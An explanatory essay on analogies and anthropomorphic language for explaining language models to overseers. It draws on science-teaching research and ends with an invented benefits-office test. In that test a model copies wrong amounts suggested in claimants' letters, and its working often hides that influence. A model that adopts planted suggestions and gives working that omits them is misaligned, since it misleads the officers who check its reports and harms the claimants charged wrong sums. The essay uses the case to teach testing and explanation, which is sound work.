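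Someone who thinks of a language model as a parrot will expect it to be misled by words that merely sound related. This happened in Barakat and Kochmar's 2026 study, when a model proposed gasoline as an analogy for gas diffusion. They will also expect the model to repeat familiar combinations of words without working anything out. But Claude 3.5 Haiku worked out the capital of the state containing Dallas by first identifying the state as Texas. Freire and colleagues note that people sometimes take the parrot metaphor to deny that models have any capacities or learned internal structure, which was not its point.

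This mistake could matter when an official removes sensitive information from a file. Suppose he deletes an applicant's nationality so that it cannot influence a model's summary, but leaves her town of birth. If he thinks of the model as a parrot, he will check only that her nationality is no longer mentioned, and not whether the model can infer it from the town, as Claude inferred Texas from Dallas.

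### Plainer words or better predictions?

Critics want people to stop describing AI systems in human terms, or at least to do so much less. Freire and colleagues trace one objection to the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who warned that a programmer who names a piece of code UNDERSTAND may come to believe that it understands. He called such names "wishful mnemonics". Melanie Mitchell applies the warning to current AI and asks for more precise and less flattering language. For example, one could say that a system's output contains the answer, rather than that the system knows it. Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues would replace "reasoning traces" with "intermediate computations", because they think the usual term has led even experts to overestimate what models can do.

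LaCroix and colleagues add that the ambiguity can benefit the people who create it. They coin "glosslighting" for using a familiar term that impresses the public while keeping a narrow technical definition to fall back on. One of their examples is the paper that popularised chain-of-thought prompting, which left open whether the network was "actually 'reasoning'", although its title includes the phrase "Elicits Reasoning". Similarly, an "agent" may be just a program that repeatedly calls a language model and other software until it meets a stopping condition. The word suggests initiative to the public, but an engineer can reply that she meant only the loop. LaCroix and colleagues do not claim that every speaker intends this, since institutions reward exciting language regardless of intent.

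The case for mental terms is that they can predict behaviour when a description of the mechanism is unavailable or too long to use. Dennett's intentional stance is the classic version of this argument, and recent research offers a stronger example than his chess one. If Claude had planned to rhyme with "rabbit", changing the plan should change the rhyme, and it did about half the time. The plainer description, "the model predicts the next piece of text", gives no reason to try that experiment.

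A critic could reply that "an internal state at the line break influences the rhyme" predicts the same result and is a weaker claim. That wording may be better for researchers. A layperson will understand "planned" more quickly, but may also assume that the model could report its plan or would stick to it, which the experiment did not show. Freire and colleagues accept mental terms as shorthand when the speaker states their scope. On that view, "planned" is acceptable if the explainer also says what researchers changed and what happened to the rhyme.

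The evidence on readers does not settle the dispute. Hou and colleagues found evidence against the idea that a few human-like verbs quickly change people's opinions, and they cite two earlier studies that also found no overall effect of such language on judgements about AI products. But Freire and colleagues describe another experiment in which presenting an AI system as an agent rather than an instrument changed how people divided responsibility for harm between the system and its creators. Neither result tests LaCroix and colleagues' claim that human-like terms attract investment and influence policy.

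People who reject a human-like term often disagree about what should replace it. Freire and colleagues list several alternatives to "hallucination", the usual word for a model's false statements. Taken literally, a hallucination is a lapse in perception, so an overseer might assume that the model normally perceives the facts and look for signs that something has gone wrong. "Confabulation" avoids the reference to perception. "Mirage" shifts attention to the reader, who sees reliability where there may be none. Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater prefer "bullshit", in the sense of text produced without concern for whether it is true. An overseer who accepts their term has no reason to expect false statements to look different from true ones, so she would check every important date, even in a well-written summary.

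## How can an analogy be chosen, limited and checked?

Every analogy for a language model fits some of its behaviour and misleads people about the rest. Science teachers have the same problem when they compare a cell to a factory or an electric current to water, and education researchers have developed methods for dealing with it. People explaining AI systems can borrow these methods, but while a teacher already knows how a cell works, someone explaining an opaque system has to run it to find out where the analogy fails.

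### Steps from the classroom

Shawn Glynn, who studies science education, developed a routine called Teaching-With-Analogies. CSUN's *Science Teaching Series*, a teaching guide from California State University, Northridge, lists six steps:

1. Introduce the target.
2. Review the source.
3. Identify the relevant features of both.
4. Map the similarities.
5. State the limits of the analogy.
6. Draw conclusions.

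The teacher explains the analogy's limits before students draw conclusions, so they know which inferences to avoid. For example, a trainer who compares a summarising tool to a new clerk would first warn caseworkers that nobody has shown that the tool can list what it left out, and then ask them how they would check a summary.

Harrison and Treagust (2006), in *Teaching and Learning with Analogies*, report that teachers regularly forgot one or more of Glynn's steps, and consider this understandable in a busy classroom. In 1998 Treagust and colleagues proposed a three-stage guide called Focus–Action–Reflection (FAR). Before the lesson, the teacher considers whether the concept is hard enough to need an analogy, what students already believe about it and which of their experiences she could use. During the lesson, she checks that students know the source and discusses with them how it is like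 and unlike the target. Afterwards, she decides whether the analogy was clear and what to change next time.

An analogy can fail even when it is carefully planned. A teacher called Sally wanted to show her class that a circuit doesn't use up current, so she compared the current to a continuous train and the energy to passengers who board at the battery and get off at the bulb. She had rehearsed with diagrams and a model train, but partway through she realised that her train was stopping for passengers, which would teach the class that current stops too. Because she knew how current behaves, she was able to abandon the comparison, tell the students what was wrong with it and explain the difference between current and energy directly.

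The evidence for the FAR guide comes mostly from its developers' experience. Harrison and Treagust say it improves understanding and reduces misconceptions, and cite one of their own case studies. Gray and Holyoak (2021), in *Teaching by Analogy*, describe a more direct test from 1990, in which Thomas Bean and colleagues taught high school students about the cell by comparing it to a factory. One group had a picture, a study guide to the matching parts and explicit instruction in how they matched. These students did better on a later test than those who had no picture, those who had only the study guide and those who read a textbook chapter. This supports explaining the matches in full, but it doesn't show how much students gain from being told the analogy's limits.

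### A source the reader knows

Analogies help people most when they already know the source (the familiar thing) well, according to several studies that Gray and Holyoak review, though the minimum knowledge needed may be fairly low. Gray and Holyoak advise teachers to explain the source fully and to start with it, because people match the parts more accurately when they work from the familiar to the unfamiliar. They also cite evidence that analogies may harm less able students, perhaps because the comparison takes mental effort that these students need for the material itself.

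Nasse's (2025) bachelor's thesis, *Domain Specificity in Supervised Machine Learning Analogies*, tested whether an explainer should draw analogies from the reader's own field. The participants, 24 first-year computer science students, all read definitions of two machine learning methods. Ten also read analogies from computer games, and the other fourteen read general ones. One of the methods labels a new case by its most similar known cases. The general analogy for it was a doctor who looks up the patients with the most similar symptoms, and the gaming analogy was a program that ranks a player by looking at players with similar statistics.

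The gaming group got 26 of 60 answers right (43.33%) and the general group 37 of 84 (44.05%). The study was too small to rule out a useful difference. Most students probably knew enough about doctors to follow the general analogy, so the result doesn't show that familiarity is unimportant. It also doesn't show whether either analogy helped, because every student read an analogy.

An analogy from a specialised field may need more limits than an ordinary one. A barrister knows far more about witnesses than a benefits officer does, so if an explainer compares an AI system to a witness, the barrister has more beliefs she could carry over to the system, and the explainer has more to check.

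A reader can also know the source of an analogy and still fail to use it. Gray and Holyoak describe an experiment from 1980 in which students had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays that would also damage the healthy tissue in their path. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. About 10% of students found it unaided. Roughly another 30% found it if they had just read about a general who sent small groups of soldiers down several roads to capture a fortress, and a further 30% after a hint that the story might help. A caseworker may likewise fail to think of an analogy weeks after learning it in training, so a reminder beside the output could help more than a longer explanation during training.

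### Correcting one analogy with another

Stating an analogy's limits may not be enough. In *Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts* (1988), Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues report that medical students often reduced a subject to the introductory analogy, even when teachers and textbooks had stressed that it was inadequate. They identify eight ways in which analogies mislead. One that is especially relevant to opaque systems occurs when an analogy describes how something looks from outside without explaining its cause, so learners supply their own.

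Medical students often compared a failing heart to an overstretched balloon. Both are enlarged and have lost force, so the comparison fits what a doctor observes. Many students then concluded that stretching makes the heart fail, as it does the balloon. But the heart weakens because the process that activates its muscle breaks down, and it enlarges as a result. Spiro and colleagues suggest a dying car battery as a better comparison, because it puts the fault in the energy supply.

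Their general remedy is to list what an analogy captures and what it misses, then choose the next analogy to fill the gap. They illustrate this with the contraction of a muscle fibre, in which many tiny arms pull on a neighbouring structure. Four of their comparisons are:

| Analogy | What it captures | What it misses or gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A rowing crew | Many small arms moving back and forth | Suggests that all the arms pull at once |
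| Two crews facing each other in one boat | The pull towards the middle | Oars slip through water, but the arms attach to something |
| A turnbuckle, a threaded device that draws two rods together | The pull towards the middle, and a limit to shortening | The individual arms |
| A galley where only some rowers are called on | Only some arms work on each stroke | How the rowers get their energy |

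The students revealed their misconceptions in open-ended discussions, not in a comparison of students taught with and without analogies, so it is unclear how many of the misconceptions the analogies caused. Spiro and colleagues also propose combining the analogies in one composite picture, but they had only informal evidence that this works and had not completed any formal tests.

Using several analogies together can also confuse people. Harrison and Treagust describe a chemistry teacher who used nine in three lessons, and warn that students who expect a single right answer may wonder what the teacher is trying to do to them. An overseer with a few minutes to read an explanation could probably take in one analogy and one correction.

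### Making the differences visible

The layout of a screen can also imply a comparison. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (Cheng and Murthy, 2026) argues that chat windows present language models as people by imitating messaging apps, with turn-taking and pauses that look like thought. The differences between models and people are much harder to see. In January 2026, for example, Claude's notice that it is an AI and can make mistakes appeared in the smallest type on the screen.

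They want interface metaphors to make the differences between people and language models as noticeable as the similarities, to signal uncertainty and likely failures, and to help users decide when to use the system. An explainer who has only observed a system's behaviour can meet these criteria. They also want a metaphor to be faithful to intermediate functions such as reasoning, as well as to inputs and outputs. The explainer can't meet that criterion because she has no evidence about those functions.

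The paper calls itself a "design provocation" and leaves studies with users to future work. Some of its suggestions would do little for oversight. Presenting a language model as a fire might remind people how much energy it uses, but would not help a caseworker notice a missing date. She needs an analogy that highlights the differences that affect whether she should accept the output.

People easily overlook the human traits that a comparison implies. *Improving University Life Science Instruction with Analogies* examined teaching plans by 75 graduate teaching assistants, most of whom had used a structured design tool systematically. Some of their analogies still contained human-like logic that the plans did not address. A template with a space for differences therefore does not guarantee that its users will note that an AI system may not intend anything.

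### One case from start to finish

The procedure below combines these methods with the planted-cue and prediction tests that researchers use on AI explanations. Teachers have tried the mapping steps in classrooms, but the use of several analogies and the interface criteria lack formal tests. None of the sources tests the full combination.

Suppose a benefits office uses a language model to work out how much claimants must repay. The office overpaid one claimant by €62 a month from January to May, so she owes 5 × €62 = €310. She writes in her letter that she thinks she owes €248. The model also gives €248, and its working counts January to May as four months, so 4 × €62 = €248. This looks like an ordinary counting mistake, and the working doesn't mention the letter. When an officer deletes the claimant's figure and reruns the file, the model gives €310.

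The explainer first has to establish that this is a pattern. Testers select 100 files for which the model reliably gives the right amount, then add a letter that suggests a wrong one. In 30 files the model switches to the suggested amount, and in 18 of those the working doesn't mention the suggestion. (All the results in this case are invented.)

The model could be like a student who copies an answer and then invents the working, or like a witness swayed by a leading question.

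| | Student who copies | Witness swayed by a question |
|---|---|---|
| Matched behaviour | Gives someone else's answer, with working that leads to it and omits where it came from | Gives the suggested answer, with details that support it and no mention of the suggestion |
| Unsupported inferences | She intends to conceal the copying, and chose the answer before writing the working | Her memory has changed, and she sincerely believes her account |
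| New input | A letter that says "this can't have gone on for long" but gives no amount | The same letter |
| Result that would count against the comparison | The amounts fall, although there was no answer to copy | The amounts stay the same, although the letter was suggestive |

Both comparisons fit the 18 files equally well, so the explainer needs the new input to choose between them. Suppose the testers add the vague letter to 50 files, and the model's amount is too low in 14 of them and too high in none. Copying can't explain this, so the witness is the better comparison. Other comparisons might fit just as well, and the result doesn't show what happens inside the model.

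The explainer can also test some of the unsupported inferences. To check for something like an altered memory, the testers return to the 30 conversations in which the model adopted the suggested amount and ask it to list the months of overpayment. A witness whose memory had changed would probably leave one out. If the model lists every month correctly in 28 of the 30, it still has access to the facts, and the explainer has to tell readers that the witness comparison fails on this point.

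Intent to conceal is harder to test. The testers could tell the model that it may use the claimant's figure if it says so. A student who hid her copying to avoid punishment would then have no reason to hide it. If the model still omits the figure, that counts against concealment to avoid punishment. But if the model mentions the figure, it may just be following the instruction. The explainer therefore shouldn't claim that the model hides anything. She also shouldn't claim that it invents the working afterwards, because in earlier experiments some models' answers changed when researchers removed the reasoning.

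Following Spiro's method, she can correct the false suggestion about memory with a second comparison, a clerk who has the file open on the desk. The officer would then read:

> If a claimant's letter suggests an amount, the model sometimes gives that amount even when it is wrong. This happened in 30 of 100 test files, and in 18 of those the working looked complete but did not mention the letter. In this respect the model is like a witness swayed by a leading question, except that it does not have to rely on memory. It is more like a clerk with the file still open on the desk, and it could usually list the right months when we asked. We do not know why it leaves the letter out of its working, or whether the working shows how it reached the amount. We tested only overpayment cases. If a letter suggests an amount or says that the overpayment was short, you can check the model's answer by deleting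 that passage and running the file again several times. If the amount changes, you will need to work it out yourself.

The main difference is in bold beside the similarity, as recommended in the interface criteria. The last paragraph would be useful even to an officer who ignored both comparisons.

### Testing the explanation on readers

The explainer still needs to find out whether the comparisons help. She could randomly assign benefits officers to two groups. Both groups would read the test results, the unknowns and the instructions, but only one group would also read the paragraph about the witness and the clerk. She needs the plain version as a control because, in the skin-lesion trial, people accepted correct advice more often after a plain sentence than after the same sentence with an analogy.

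The officers would then predict the model's answers to new files that testers had already run through the model several times. Some files should fall within the range where the explainer has evidence for the comparison, such as letters that suggest a slightly wrong amount. Others should fall outside it, such as a letter suggesting that the claimant owes €9,000. Most witnesses would reject such an absurd suggestion, but nobody yet knows whether the model would.

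The explainer should calculate the simulatability gain separately for each kind of file. The percentages in this example are shares of correct predictions:

| | Without the comparisons | With the comparisons | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the range | 60% | 75% | +15 points |
| Outside the range | 70% | 55% | −15 points |
| Average, with equal numbers of files | 65% | 65% | 0 |

In this invented result, the average shows neither the benefit nor the harm. The officers have learned the pattern but apply it where it doesn't hold. The explainer could state the limit more clearly and test again, or drop the comparisons and keep the plain version.

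Studies of science teaching offer some precedents for separating the scores. In *Use of Analogy in Learning Scientific Concepts*, Donnelly and McDaniel compared literal texts with analogies and tested basic details and inferences separately. Vosniadou and Skopeliti point out in *Evaluating the effects of analogy enriched text on the learning of science* that studies can disagree about whether analogies help because readers' prior knowledge and the measures of learning differ. The explainer should therefore ask the officers beforehand what they think a leading question does to a witness, because an officer who believes that swayed witnesses are lying will read the comparison as an accusation of dishonesty.

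The officers should also rate their confidence in each prediction, because an officer who is confidently wrong is less likely to rerun a file. *When Analogies Harm* examined whether analogies in science texts affect how accurately readers judge their own learning. Finally, they should say which files they would rerun, because someone who predicts the model's mistakes correctly may still not take the time to check for them.
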